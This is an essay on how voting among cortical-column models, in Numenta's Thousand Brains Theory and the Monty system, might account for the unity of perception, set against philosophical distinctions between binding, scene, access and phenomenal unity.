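# Voting among cortical-column models and the unity of conscious perception

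## Cortical columns, consensus and the meanings of unity

A person who looks at a coffee mug while holding it senses many parts of it at once. Light from the rim and light from the handle fall on different patches of the retina, each fingertip presses on a different spot, and these signals travel to different patches of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Yet the person perceives one mug. Jeff Hawkins and colleagues at the company Numenta developed the Thousand Brains Theory, in which thousands of small patches of neocortex each hold a model of the whole mug. The patches reach a consensus by exchanging "votes" about what they are sensing, without a central region that puts the parts together. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that continues the research, has built an artificial system called Monty based on the same design.

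Philosophers use the term "unity of consciousness" for the way a person's experiences at a given moment seem to belong together. The term covers several different things, and voting might explain only some of them.

### The column hypothesis

Neurons in almost all of the neocortex are arranged in layers, usually six. A cortical column runs through all the layers at right angles to the surface and is about 0.3 to 0.6 mm across. Its neurons respond to input from the same small patch of skin or retina, while neurons in the next column respond to a neighbouring or partly overlapping patch. The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle described this arrangement in 1957, after recording from single neurons in the part of the cat's cortex that processes touch.

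Mountcastle went on to argue, more boldly, that all regions of the neocortex are fundamentally the same, that a region's inputs mostly determine whether it serves sight or touch, and that the column is the unit that repeats. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) takes this argument as its starting point. If he was right, columns process signals from a fingertip and signals from the eye in the same way. It has been difficult to explain what one small circuit could do that would be enough for both touch and sight, let alone for language or mathematics.

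Neuroscientists do not agree that columns are real units. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams called their 2005 review "The cortical column: a structure without a function". Hawkins and colleagues themselves describe the column as "a convenience of nomenclature" with no physical border. In 2019 they took it to cover about a square millimetre of cortex, which is more than the diameter above would give. Counts therefore vary, but even the lowest leaves a great many models to reconcile. Hawkins puts the human total at 150,000, whereas dividing the estimated 200 million minicolumns (thin strands of around a hundred neurons) by the 50 to 100 in each column gives two to four million.

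### A model of the whole mug in every column

Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) propose in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* that every cortical column, including those in the first regions to receive sensory input, learns models of whole objects. In the usual account of perception, early regions detect edges, later ones combine edges into contours and textures, and regions represent complete objects only after several steps. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay keep a role for hierarchy but reject this division of labour.

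A column that receives input from one fingertip can do this only if it tracks where the fingertip is. It therefore needs a reference frame, a coordinate system that is fixed to the object and turns with it. "Five centimetres below the rim" is the same place on the mug whether the mug is upright or on its side, and whichever finger touches it.

Hawkins and colleagues borrow their mechanism from research on navigation. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, an older structure next to the hippocampus, and each one fires at regularly spaced points as an animal walks around a room. They keep tracking the animal's position in the dark because the brain updates them with an internal copy of its movement commands. One group of grid cells cannot identify a location because its pattern repeats, but groups with different spacings can do so together. According to the 2019 paper, ten groups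 that each distinguish twenty positions could together distinguish 20<sup>10</sup>, or about ten trillion, places. Hawkins and colleagues propose that similar cells in every cortical column track the position of a patch of skin or retina relative to an object.

When the finger touches the rim of the mug, cells in layer 4 of the column respond to a curved edge, and cells in layer 6 represent the finger's place on the mug. Connections between the layers store this pairing. When the finger slides to the handle, the movement signal shifts the location in layer 6, a new feature arrives in layer 4, and the column stores that pairing too. Cells in layer 3 stay active throughout and represent the mug itself. In this way, a column can learn an object far larger than the area its patch of skin can touch at once.

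Some evidence supports this idea. Brain imaging has found grid-like signals in human prefrontal and parietal cortex, and researchers recording from the touch area of the rat's cortex reported cells that behave like grid cells. These findings fall far short of showing that every column contains such cells, which remains a prediction.

If the prediction holds, the brain has many models of the mug, some built from touch and others from sight, each based on a different sample of the evidence. A column on its own would usually need several movements to tell a mug from a bowl. Lateral connections, which link columns without running up or down a hierarchy, let the columns narrow the options together, often within one glance or one grasp. Hawkins and colleagues write that these connections also unite the senses into "a singular percept". The strength of that claim depends on which kind of unity they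 mean.

### Four kinds of unity

The most useful distinctions come from Bayne and Chalmers's *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003) and from *The Phenomenal Field* (2010), the opening chapter of Bayne's later book on the subject. Four of these distinctions matter for voting.

**Binding** joins features into one object. The person experiences the mug's white colour, curved shape and warmth as belonging to the same thing. Bayne and Chalmers call this objectual unity and define it by how things seem to the subject. Someone who hallucinates a red book still experiences the redness and the rectangular shape as features of one book. By contrast, a person who sees a car but hears its engine as coming from behind has two experiences of one car without binding them.

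Bayne and Chalmers point out that the term "binding problem" covers two problems. The first is an engineering problem: how a viewer correctly reports a red square and a blue circle, rather than a blue square and a red circle, when the visual system represents colour and shape partly in different places. The second is why the viewer experiences the colour and the shape together. A complete solution to the engineering problem might not explain this.

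**Scene unity** places several objects in one space. For example, the mug stands to the left of a lamp, within reach of the person's right hand. Bayne describes features combining into objects, and objects combining into scenes, with spatial relations to one another and to the perceiver. The Thousand Brains Theory does not explain this structure by voting alone. When a mug carries a printed logo, Hawkins and colleagues propose that a column in a lower region represents the logo while a column in a higher region represents the mug, even though both receive input from the same spot. Hierarchical connections then record, location by location, where the logo sits on the mug. Since the two columns correctly represent different objects, consensus cannot mean that every column in the cortex represents the same object.

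A person has access to a content when it is available for speech, reasoning and the deliberate control of action. Two contents have **access unity** when they are available together, so that the person can use their conjunction in the same ways. Someone who sees the mug and feels a burning pain in the hand can report both at once, and can put the mug down because of the pain. The two contents have access unity even if the person does neither.

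Access unity can fail, and Bayne and Chalmers illustrate this with a 1960 experiment by George Sperling. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds, then played a tone that indicated which row to report. Whichever row it was, they named 3.3 of its four letters on average, which suggests that about ten of the twelve letters were available when the tone sounded. When he asked for the whole grid, they named only 4.5. On the natural reading, each row was accessible but all three rows together were not, because a bottleneck limited how much could reach report. Bayne and Chalmers also allow that people may have access to all the letters at first and lose it in the act of reporting.

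**Phenomenal unity** concerns experience itself. There is something it is like to see the mug and something it is like to feel the pain. If the two experiences have phenomenal unity, there is also something it is like to have them together, as parts of a larger experience that, in Bayne and Chalmers's term, "subsumes" them. Bayne and Chalmers find no sign that this unity broke down for Sperling's subjects. Whether the letters looked sharp or hazy, there was presumably something it was like to see the whole grid. A failure of access unity therefore does not show that phenomenal unity failed.

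Bayne seems to have changed his view of how far phenomenal unity can exist without access unity. In 2003 he and Chalmers suggested that split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres, might have a single field of experience that they could access only piece by piece. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008), Bayne objected that split-brain patients, unlike Sperling's subjects, don't say that they saw more than they could report. He also found it plausible that phenomenal unity affects the content of experience. On a principle he called closure, if a person's experiences of A and of B are phenomenally unified, then the person has an experience of A and B. Someone could reject closure by treating phenomenal unity as basic. Anyone who accepts it should expect a theory of perception to explain how the brain represents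 the mug as both white and warm, and not only how one part of the brain represents white and another part warm.

### From one object to one perspective

While holding the mug, the person may also hear a refrigerator humming, feel a stiff shoulder and worry about being late. These experiences have no object in common, and the worry has no location in the kitchen. Yet there is something it is like to have them all at once, and a full description of the person's state of mind would have to include it. A single perspective adds this joint experience to the perception of single objects. A brain that bound every feature to the right object and put every object in the right place would still lack a single perspective if the resulting experiences were not had together.

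Perceiving coherent objects and having a unified field of experience can probably each occur without the other. People with integrative agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition, no longer experience objects as coherent wholes, but Bayne sees every reason to suspect that they keep a unified field of experience. Conversely, two people looking at the same mug each perceive one object, and they can talk until they agree about every detail of it, but no experience contains both of theirs. *Phenomenal Unity*, the next chapter of Bayne's book, gives a similar example, in which no experience contains both Bayne's hearing of a trumpet and someone else's. Columns in one brain are linked far more closely than two people in conversation, and those links may unify experience. If they do, it must be through something more than agreement, since agreement alone does not unify the two people's experiences.

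A brain with thousands of models does not necessarily have thousands of experiences. Bayne considers a person who watches an ant crawl across their skin and also feels it. He thinks the person has one experience of the ant's motion, supported by two streams of processing, either of which would have been sufficient. (Other philosophers would count two experiences, because seeing motion seems different from feeling it.) In his view, experiences are states of the whole organism, and counting brain mechanisms is a poor way to count them. Bayne and Chalmers likewise distinguish phenomenal unity from the use of any single brain area. So even if the brain has no centre, as the Thousand Brains Theory holds, a person may still have a single perspective.

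Bayne and Chalmers defend a strong claim about this kind of unity, the unity thesis. It holds that, necessarily, all the conscious states a subject has at one time are parts of a single total state. In *The Unity of Consciousness*, Bayne narrows the claim to human beings as they are now, and grants that new surgery might divide a stream of consciousness or that other species might have divided ones. Masrour, in *Unity Mereology and Connectivity*, asks what "necessarily" can mean after that concession. Duindam (2020), in *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis*, argues that the thesis becomes trivially true on any plausible definition of a subject. Sydney Shoemaker, reviewing Bayne's book, complains that Bayne never explains what it is for one experience to be part of another. This objection matters most here because, without such an explanation, it is hard to say what a network of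 columns would have to do to turn many states into parts of one. The distinction between access and phenomenal unity does not depend on the thesis, though, since even a philosopher who thinks that people often lack phenomenal unity needs the concept to say so.

### What voting would have to produce

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in the 1980s, starts from the fact that the brain does most of its work in specialised processes outside awareness. The theory holds that a content becomes conscious through global broadcast, which makes it available to many of those processes at once. In a 1993 passage that Bayne quotes, Baars describes conscious experience as "limited to a single internally consistent content at any given moment".

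A consensus among columns looks rather like such a content. But Bayne doubts that consistency is the right test. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to a viewer who knows they are equal, and both the appearance and the judgement can be conscious. He adds that even if conscious contents were always consistent, consistency would be at best one condition for unity.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, begins with experience and treats its unity as essential. It identifies a conscious entity with a complex, which is a set of units with more integrated information than any set that overlaps it. Integrated information, or phi, measures how far a system's causal power over itself exceeds that of its parts taken separately.

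Voting, as Hawkins and colleagues describe it, settles the identity of an object, so of the four kinds of unity it is closest to binding. Theories of consciousness differ in which kind they require. Global workspace theory mainly requires access unity, meaning that many processes can use the same contents. Integrated information theory requires phenomenal unity, which it ties to the causal structure of the network, whatever the columns agree on. Daniel Dennett, who held that much of the apparent unity of consciousness is an illusion, would have required less than either theory. "A singular percept" could mean only that the columns have all settled on "mug", or it could mean one experience of a white, warm mug in a kitchen. Which kinds of unity voting could produce depends largely on what a column sends to the others when it votes.

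## How columns vote

Hawkins and his collaborators have worked out voting in detail twice, first in 2017 as a network of simulated neurons and later as the algorithm that runs in Monty. A vote carries only an object's identity in the 2017 version, but in Monty it also carries a location, so modules sensing a mug have to agree on where they are on it as well as what it is.

### Simulated neurons

In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure*, Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) gave each simulated column an input layer and an output layer. The input layer corresponds to layer 4 of the cortex, and its activity changes with every movement. The output layer corresponds to layers 2 and 3, and its activity is stable while the object stays the same. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui did not yet have a full account of how a column would work out its location on an object, so the simulations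 supply the location to the input layer.

In the output layer, about 40 active cells out of 4,096 represent an object. Two random sets of that size share less than one cell on average, so the layer can represent several objects at once by activating all their sets together. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a cube and a wedge. The first touch is on a feature that both shapes have at that location, so the cells for both become active. The second is on a feature that only the cube has, so the wedge's cells become inactive. The third touch would be ambiguous by itself, but the layer continues to represent only the cube because the cube's cells already support one another.

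Two kinds of input determine which cells become active. Driving input can make a cell fire, while modulatory input only brings the cell closer to firing, which gives it an advantage over competing cells when driving input arrives. An output cell gets its driving input from the input layer of its own column. Its modulatory input comes from output cells that represent the same object, both in its own column and in others, and the part from other columns is called the vote.

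The simulation applies this in two stages. It first adds up the driving input to each output cell *k*:

o<sub>k</sub>(t) = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> I[f<sub>ijk</sub> ≥ θ<sub>c</sub>] · a<sub>ij</sub>(t)

Here a<sub>ij</sub>(t) is 1 if a given input cell is active at time *t* and 0 if it is not, and f<sub>ijk</sub> is the strength of that cell's connection to *k*. The term I[…] is 1 for connections strong enough to count and 0 for the rest. The total is therefore the number of active input cells with a working connection to *k*. In the second stage, cell *k* becomes active only if

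o<sub>k</sub>(t) ≥ θ<sub>p</sub> and ρ<sub>k</sub>(t−1) ≥ ξ(t−1).

The first condition requires enough driving input. In the second, ρ<sub>k</sub> measures the cell's modulatory support at the previous time step, and ξ is the support of the cell with the fortieth-highest support. If fewer than forty cells have any support, ξ is zero and every cell with enough driving input becomes active, which is how several candidates come to be active together.

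Suppose one column's touch is compatible with objects A and B, and another's with B and C. At first, each column activates the cells for both of its candidates. At the next time step, the B cells in the first column have support from B cells in both columns, while the A cells have support only from one another. The B cells win and the A cells fall silent. In the second column, the C cells lose to the B cells in the same way, so both columns now represent B.

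The second column cannot push the first towards C, because nothing under the first column's sensor drives its C cells. Support from other columns counts only for cells that the column's own input already drives. The word "vote" is therefore slightly misleading, since a majority cannot make a column recognise an object that its own input rules out.

A single column applies the same rule over time. If one touch fits A and B and the next fits B and C, the column settles on B. In this model, a vote from a neighbour therefore narrows a column's options in much the same way as another touch by the column itself.

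Columns can vote without sharing a common code. Each one represents the mug with its own set of cells, and training strengthens the lateral connections between these sets because their cells are active at the same time. A vote from one column favours "mug" in another only because the two columns have sensed mugs together before.

### What the 2017 simulations found

Hawkins and colleagues tested the network on artificial objects, each with ten features at ten locations. In the recognition tests, the features came from a library of 5 to 30, so different objects shared many features. In the example they illustrate, a single column needed 11 sensations to identify the object, while a network of three columns needed 4.

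Each of those 4 sensations gave the network three features at once, or 12 in total, so the three columns took less time than the single column but sampled about as much of the object. Hawkins and colleagues also compared their networks with an ideal observer, a program that stores every feature and location and picks the object that matches most of them. Networks of several columns came close to an ideal observer that received the same number of features per sensation. Voting in this model pools the columns' evidence efficiently, and there is no sign that it extracts anything beyond what the columns have sensed.

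Hawkins and colleagues compare having one column to "looking at the world through a straw". When they tested recognition of 100 learned objects, the average number of sensations needed to recognise an object fell steeply as they added columns, and eventually reached one. Adding columns increased memory capacity much less. A single column recognised up to 400 objects without error, and each additional column raised that limit by less than the one before.

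Hawkins and colleagues counted an object as recognised only if every column's output matched the stored pattern for that object and no other. This standard is demanding, but the simulated objects made it easier to meet than real ones would, because they were lists of features with no surfaces and no changes of orientation. They also expected the limited reach of lateral connections to restrict voting in the cortex. Columns in the first visual region could recognise a small printed letter, but if the letter filled much of the retina, its parts would be too far apart for those columns to combine, and a higher region would have to recognise it.

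Another weakness of the 2017 vote is that it carries only the object's identity. Two columns could agree on "mug" when one touches a rim and the other a handle, even if the distance between their sensors fits no mug that either has learned. Monty's algorithm addresses this.

### Hypotheses in Monty

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first quantitative tests of Monty. Monty does not simulate neurons. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ*, the first version leaves out grid cells, sparse neural codes and the branching dendrites of the 2017 model so that developers can follow and correct what the system does. Good results from Monty therefore count in favour of voting as a way to recognise objects, but they are not evidence that cortical neurons vote as the 2017 model proposes.

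Monty explores 77 household objects in a simulator. Each learning module, the counterpart of a column, receives data from a small camera patch: the location of one point on the object, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as colour and curvature. The module's model of a mug is a set of such points in a reference frame fixed to the mug.

To recognise an object, the module keeps a list of hypotheses. Each has four parts:

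(m<sub>k</sub>, R<sub>k</sub>, x<sub>k</sub>, e<sub>k</sub>)

Each hypothesis in a module includes an object, such as a mug, and the object's rotation relative to a body-centred coordinate system that all the modules share. It also includes the sensor's location on the object, in the object's own reference frame. Each hypothesis has a score for the evidence. "Upright mug, sensor on the rim" and "upside-down mug, sensor on the rim" are separate hypotheses with separate scores, and a module can have thousands of hypotheses.

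When the sensor moves by an amount *v*, the module rotates that movement into the frame of each hypothesis and updates the location:

x<sub>k</sub>(t) = x<sub>k</sub>(t−1) + R<sub>k</sub><sup>−1</sup> v(t)

The column then compares the new observation with the points stored near that location in its model. A good match raises the score. A surface facing the wrong way can lower it, but a mismatch in colour cannot. Leadholm and colleagues chose this asymmetry so that shape would matter more than colour, since a mug can be any colour.

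A single module can identify objects in this way if it moves enough, but voting lets it use what other modules have already found. *Trying to understand voting process*, a thread on the project's forum, gives the example of two modules sensing the same coffee mug. One has sensed only the curved side, which would fit a plain cylinder equally well. The other has also sensed the handle, so its vote can lead the first module to identify the mug without moving to the handle.

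### Sending a vote

The two sensors are at different places on the mug, so the sending module cannot pass on its own location unchanged. Monty first computes the displacement between them in the shared coordinate system:

d = x<sub>receiver</sub> − x<sub>sender</sub>

Then, for every hypothesis it will send, the module rotates this displacement into the object's frame and adds it to its own location:

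x̂<sub>k</sub> = x<sub>k</sub> + R<sub>k</sub><sup>−1</sup> d

The result is the place where the *other* sensor should be if the hypothesis is right.

For example, locations on a mug 10 cm tall can be written as the distance to the right of its central axis followed by the height above its base. One hypothesis puts the sending module's sensor on the rim, at (4, 10). The receiving module's sensor is 3 cm further right and 5 cm lower, so *d* is (3, −5). If the mug is upright, the receiving module's sensor should be at (7, 5), halfway up the mug, where the handle is. If the mug is upside down, the rotation reverses the sign of both numbers in *d* and the prediction becomes (1, 15), which is in empty air 5 cm beyond the rim. A receiving module whose sensor is on a handle would have a hypothesis near the first location and none near the second, so the vote favours the upright mug.

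This is why Leadholm and colleagues insist that Monty checks both that two modules detect parts of mugs and that the parts are in the right arrangement. Monty recalculates the displacement from the current observations, so the method should also work for sensors that move independently, such as fingers on different hands.

Before it sends its votes, the module rescales its evidence to run from −1 to 1. Leadholm and colleagues specify the range, and the simplest formula that produces it is

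ê<sub>k</sub> = 2(e<sub>k</sub> − e<sub>min</sub>) / (e<sub>max</sub> − e<sub>min</sub>) − 1

where e<sub>min</sub> and e<sub>max</sub> are the module's lowest and highest scores. The module usually sends only hypotheses whose evidence exceeds a threshold. An answer in *Trying to understand voting process* adds that it sends them at every matching step, even if it sent the same ones at the step before.

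The receiving module looks for its own hypotheses about the same object with locations close to those in the vote, and changes their scores in proportion to the closeness. For a single vote, a simplified version of the update is

e<sub>j</sub> ← e<sub>j</sub> + w · c · ê<sub>k</sub>

where *c* runs from 0 for a distant location to 1 for a perfect match, and *w* is the weight of the vote.

### A worked vote

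This simplified example uses invented scores. Each module has one hypothesis per object, all the locations match (so *c* is 1), both modules send all their hypotheses, and votes have a weight of 1. Module 1 has sensed a part that fits a mug or a bowl, and Module 2 has sensed one that fits a mug or a can.

| Object | Module 1 before | Vote from module 2 | Module 1 after | Module 2 before | Vote from module 1 | Module 2 after |
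|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 6 | +1 | 7 | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| Bowl | 6 | −1 | 5 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Can | 2 | +1 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

Each module began with a tie, and the mug now leads by two points in both. The pattern is the same as with A, B and C above, but the mechanism differs. In module 1 the can gained a point, although that module's own observations counted against it. Monty's votes can strengthen a hypothesis that the receiving module's own observations barely support, which the 2017 rule does not allow.

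The exchange also discards how much evidence each module has. Module 1's top score was 6 and module 2's was 5, but both became +1. Module 1 would have sent the same votes if it had started with scores of 60, 60 and 20.

If the modules sent only their leading hypotheses, which Monty's threshold makes more likely, the −1 votes would disappear. Module 1 would end with mug 7, bowl 6 and can 3, and module 2 with mug 6, can 5 and bowl 2. The mug would still lead in both, but by one point instead of two.

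Suppose the sensors stay still and the modules exchange all their hypotheses a second time. Module 1's scores become mug 8, bowl 4 and can 3, and module 2's become mug 7, can 3 and bowl 2. The mug's lead has doubled from two points to four in each module without any new observation, because each module has counted the other's evidence twice. In normal operation, new observations arrive between votes, but the modules still send the earlier evidence again with the new. Agreement among modules that have been voting for a while is therefore weaker confirmation than the same agreement among modules that have never communicated.

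### Speed and accuracy

Leadholm and colleagues tested voting with a grid of camera patches that move together, like neighbouring patches of the retina. Each patch fed one learning module, and every module exchanged votes with every other. They varied the number of modules, and the system they illustrate has eight.

A module converges when the score of its best hypothesis exceeds all its other scores by a set margin:

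e<sub>best</sub> − θ<sub>converge</sub> > e<sub>j</sub>, for every other hypothesis *j*

Monty stopped once two modules had converged, however many modules it contained. With more modules, it reached this point in far fewer steps, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

Part of that gain in speed would probably have occurred without voting, because the quickest two modules are likely to finish sooner when there are more modules. If modules never communicated and each took between 0 and 100 steps to converge, with every duration equally likely, the second to converge would take 67 steps on average in a system of two and 22 in a system of eight. Monty's modules are not independent, since they move together over one object, so the effect should be smaller. To measure what voting itself adds, Leadholm and colleagues would have to run the same modules with voting switched off, and they do not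 describe such a test.

The stopping rule also requires little consensus. In the 2017 simulations, every column had to represent the right object, whereas an eight-module Monty can give its answer while six modules have yet to converge. Votes also do not indicate whether their sender has converged, so no module could apply the rule by counting the votes it receives.

Monty does not need voting to be accurate. In other tests in the same paper, which did not rely on voting, it identified 98.6% of objects at rotations it had learned, and 88.1% when Leadholm and colleagues combined unfamiliar rotations with sensor noise. They compare recognition without voting to recognising an object with one finger, which works but takes longer than using the whole hand.

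These models are tiny compared with the neocortex. Eight modules that all vote with one another need 56 one-way connections, while the 150,000 columns that Hawkins estimates for a human would need about 22.5 billion. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins says that voting works well even if a column's long-range connections reach only a small, random subset of other columns (quoted by markNZed in *Paper referenced in A Thousand Brains* on Numenta's forum). That may be right, but neither Leadholm and colleagues nor the 2017 experiment on the number of columns tested it, because both connected every module to every other.

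### Votes between the senses

A vote contains only an object, a location and a score, with no colours, textures or temperatures. In principle, then, a module that receives touch could vote with one that receives vision, which is the case that matters most for a person who sees and holds a mug. Leadholm and colleagues left a demonstration of this to future work.

One obstacle to voting is that modules that learn without labels each create their own identifiers for objects, and these do not match across modules. In the published tests, Monty learned with labels, so "mug" meant the same thing in every module. The Thousand Brains Project's *Generalize Voting to Associative Connections* proposes that modules learn which identifiers tend to occur together, and compares the mismatch to the one between cortical columns, each of which has its own neural code. The 2017 network solved a version of this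 problem by strengthening connections between cells that were active together.

Reference frames raise a similar difficulty. The formula for shifting a location gives a useful answer only if both modules measure the mug from the same origin and in the same directions. If one module puts the origin at the base and another at the rim, a correct prediction from the first will point to the wrong place in the second. *Review of Reference Frame Transforms in Monty*, a project meeting in August 2025, covered problems with voting on locations and an alternative in which modules would vote on one common location. In *About reference frames*, a forum discussion, a researcher on the project calls common reference frames "a strong hypothesis", because voting between senses and between independently moving sensors still needs a solution.

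The project has also described the role of rotation in different ways. In November 2024, the Thousand Brains Project's *Use Pose for Voting* listed sending pose hypotheses as a future improvement. A year later, Leadholm and colleagues described a vote as a set of messages that each include a pose. These descriptions may differ less than they appear to, because in the 2025 algorithm the sender uses its hypothesis about the object's rotation to calculate the location it sends, but the receiver compares locations and does not directly compare rotations.

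The basic design was still in place in 2026. The module that accumulates evidence for hypotheses was the default in February, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence Based Learning Module*. In April, the project's documentation still described voting across the senses as something to explore.

### After the vote

Suppose one module's patch shows the white side of the mug and another's shows a dark logo. Voting can bring both modules to the same hypothesis, "mug, upright, just here". Their votes don't include the colors or the series of observations that led to the hypothesis. Each module has the features its own sensor supplied and the effect of other modules' votes on its scores.

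The modules keep separate models and hypotheses after reaching consensus. In the worked example, module 1 still has a bowl with 5 points and a can with 3 after the vote. The mug leads in both modules, but each has its own model of it and its own location on it, and no further store combines the two. Similarly, each of the 2017 columns ends up with a different set of active cells for the same object.

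Action is different, because a sensor can go to only one place at a time. Any module in Monty can propose a goal, which is a position and orientation for the sensor to take up next. To choose one, the module compares its two leading hypotheses. If they are a mug and a soup can, it lines up its models of both at the place where the sensor seems to be, then looks for the point on the mug that lies furthest from any point on the can:

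i* = argmax<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> ‖x<sub>mug,i</sub> − x<sub>can,j</sub>‖

The formula selects the point *i* on the mug that is farthest from its nearest point *j* on the can. This point is usually on the handle. If the sensor finds a handle there, the can loses most of its support. A module can use the same method to decide between two rotations of one object. In tests with a finger-like sensor that already followed edges and curves, these goals raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

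When several modules propose goals, the motor system carries out the one with the highest confidence value, without a vote among the modules. A goal's confidence value is the score of the module's best hypothesis divided by the number of observations the module has received. Unlike a vote, this value preserves some of the strength of the module's evidence. It can also reflect other modules' support, because their votes have already changed the score. For example, if one module's best hypothesis has 12 points after four observations and another's has 20 points after ten, their confidence values are 3 and 2. The sensor moves to the first module's goal, even if the second module favours a different object.

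## The case that consensus makes perception one

Monty's modules can all settle on "mug" while each has its own model of it, and nothing combines those models. Hawkins believes the cortex of a person holding a real mug works the same way, and that agreement among the models explains why the person perceives a single mug.

### Fusion without a centre

Signals from the eyes, ears and skin enter the cortex through different regions. In 2019, Hawkins and colleagues proposed "a decentralized model of sensor fusion", in which visual columns have models of how a mug looks, touch columns have models of how it feels, and no model anywhere in the cortex includes both. They rejected the natural alternative that the signals later converge on a higher region, which builds one model of the mug's look and feel. Their proposal involves fusion only in a weak sense, because the senses come to share only the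 object's identity.

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins applies the idea directly to the unity of perception. In a passage from Goodreads' *A Thousand Brains Quotes*, a reader-submitted collection, he asks why a cup feels like one thing when the brain has thousands of models of it. He also asks how the sound of the cup landing on a table joins the sight and feel of it. He notes that connections in the cortex run in every direction instead of converging on one place, and thinks this is partly why binding has seemed so mysterious. He answers, "Your perception is the consensus the columns reach by voting."

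People close to the research had been less confident a few years earlier. A 2018 thread on Numenta's forum was titled *Does the HTM model have a solution to the binding problem?*, referring to Hierarchical Temporal Memory, the company's model of the cortex. The first reply was "A solution? Today? No", although its writer thought the model was moving in the right direction. Numenta had published its voting simulations the year before, so the writer apparently did not think they solved the problem. Others in the thread suggested that voting might be the solution if columns could pass their influence from neighbour to neighbour.

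### What a person is aware of

Hawkins went further in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jeff Hawkins*) soon after the book appeared. He said that "we are only consciously able to perceive the voting", not what goes on "under the hood".

Hawkins gave the example of looking at a water bottle. His eyes move about three times a second, and each movement brings completely new input to the visual cortex, causing many neurons to switch on and off. The voting neurons stay constant because the columns continue to agree that there is a bottle about two feet away in a certain pose. According to Hawkins, the rest of a column's activity isn't shared with anything else, so a person can't describe it or recall it later, but the long-range connections are accessible to language and short-term memory. He estimated that people are unaware of 95% or even 98% of what happens in their brains, but did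 not base the figure on a measurement.

This is mainly an argument about access. If only the consensus reaches the systems for speech and memory, people can report only the consensus, and their reports will describe one bottle. To draw a conclusion about experience, Hawkins also needs the premise that people experience only what they can report or remember. Sperling's experiment with grids of letters is one reason to doubt that premise, since his subjects may have seen more than they could report.

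The claim that a column shares only its votes is also hard to reconcile with later work by Hawkins and colleagues. The August 2026 revision of *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* describes several other signals that leave a column. Cells in layer 5 send motor commands to older parts of the brain and a copy to the next cortical region. Cells in layer 6 send lower regions feedback about locations on an object. If people are unaware of these signals, the reason cannot be that the signals stay inside the column. And if votes contain as little information as Monty's do, awareness made up only of votes would omit the white of the mug, which people do experience.

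In the chapter on consciousness in *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins treats awareness as the memory of one's own recent mental states. *Hawkins's Thousand-Brain Remembered Modeling*, Closer to Truth's profile of his views, says that voting provides "a mechanistic account of perceptual unity", but that he does not claim to have solved the hard problem of why any brain process comes with felt experience.

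### What the consensus would explain

The 2026 paper lists faster object recognition and recognition despite noise as the two benefits of voting among columns. Both concern recognition, even though Hawkins and colleagues introduce voting as the process that unites the senses in "a singular percept". Hawkins's other statements suggest further benefits, some more closely related to experience.

One feature that voting might explain is the steadiness of perception. A mug does seem to stay the same while the eyes jump around it, so explaining this would explain something in experience. But voting explains less of it than the Fridman interview suggests. In the theory, a column's layer 3 cells stay active as its sensor moves, even if the column has no neighbours. Voting adds agreement among columns about which object they are sensing.

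The theory relies on another mechanism when the head moves. If a reader tilts their head by 20 degrees, the eyes make up for only a little of the rotation, so the letters fall on the retina at an angle, but the text still looks level. Hawkins and colleagues propose that cells in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, undo the rotation separately for each column. They suggest that the same mechanism could explain why people adapt within about a week to glasses that turn the world upside down. If they are right, much of the stability of the perceived world is in place before any column votes.

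A second possible benefit is that recognition should survive the loss of some columns. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui described their network's learning and recognition as "robust" in *Why Does the Neocortex Have Layers and Columns* (2017). In their simulations, a single column could identify an object, though more slowly than three columns together. This suggests that a network that lost two of its three columns should still recognise the object. However, the inference comes from comparing networks built at different sizes, which is weaker evidence than removing columns from a trained network.

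Damage to a real brain has more severe effects. The visual cortex has a "what" pathway for identifying objects and a "where" pathway for locating and reaching for them, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that people with damage to the first can lose the ability to recognise objects by sight. If columns in the earliest visual regions also have models of whole objects, some of that ability should remain.

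Hawkins could reply that columns in the primary visual cortex, V1, can model only small objects, such as tiny printed letters. If so, a patient whose damage spares V1 should still be able to read tiny letters, provided that V1's output can reach the regions that control speech or action. But this would test recognition rather than the unity of experience, because a person who recognised a mug more slowly after an injury might have just as unified an experience as before.

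If every column ends up with the result of the vote, the brain also doesn't need a final region to collect the votes and send out the result. Anatomists have estimated that about 40% of all possible connections between cortical regions exist, which Hawkins and colleagues point out is far more than a strict hierarchy would require. Many of these connections run between the hemispheres or between regions that handle different senses.

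Such a system could also work with few connections per column. A reply in the thread begun by markNZed explains that when 1% of a population of neurons is active, a cell needs only 20 to 30 synapses with active neurons to recognise the pattern, whether the population has ten thousand neurons or a million. Adding voters therefore does not require more voting synapses for each column. Distance may not be a serious obstacle either. According to *Does the HTM model have a solution to the binding problem?*, columns in a Numenta simulation could reach agreement through intermediaries, although it took slightly longer.

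The lack of a central place where the columns' outputs meet bears on experience only indirectly, by undermining one argument against decentralised theories, that a single perception requires a single location. Philosophers who never accepted that argument, such as Bayne and Chalmers, still need to know what makes many states parts of one experience.

### Whole objects in early sensory cortex

Columns that serve different senses can vote together only if they represent something in common. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the columns must represent whole objects. An edge in one part of the visual field is poor evidence of which edge a fingertip will feel, so columns that detected only simple features could share little useful information across the senses. Seeing a mug, however, is good evidence of what the hand will feel. Anatomists have found direct connections between the primary regions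 for vision, hearing and touch. Hawkins and colleagues argue that these connections are puzzling if the regions detect only features, but make sense if they represent objects.

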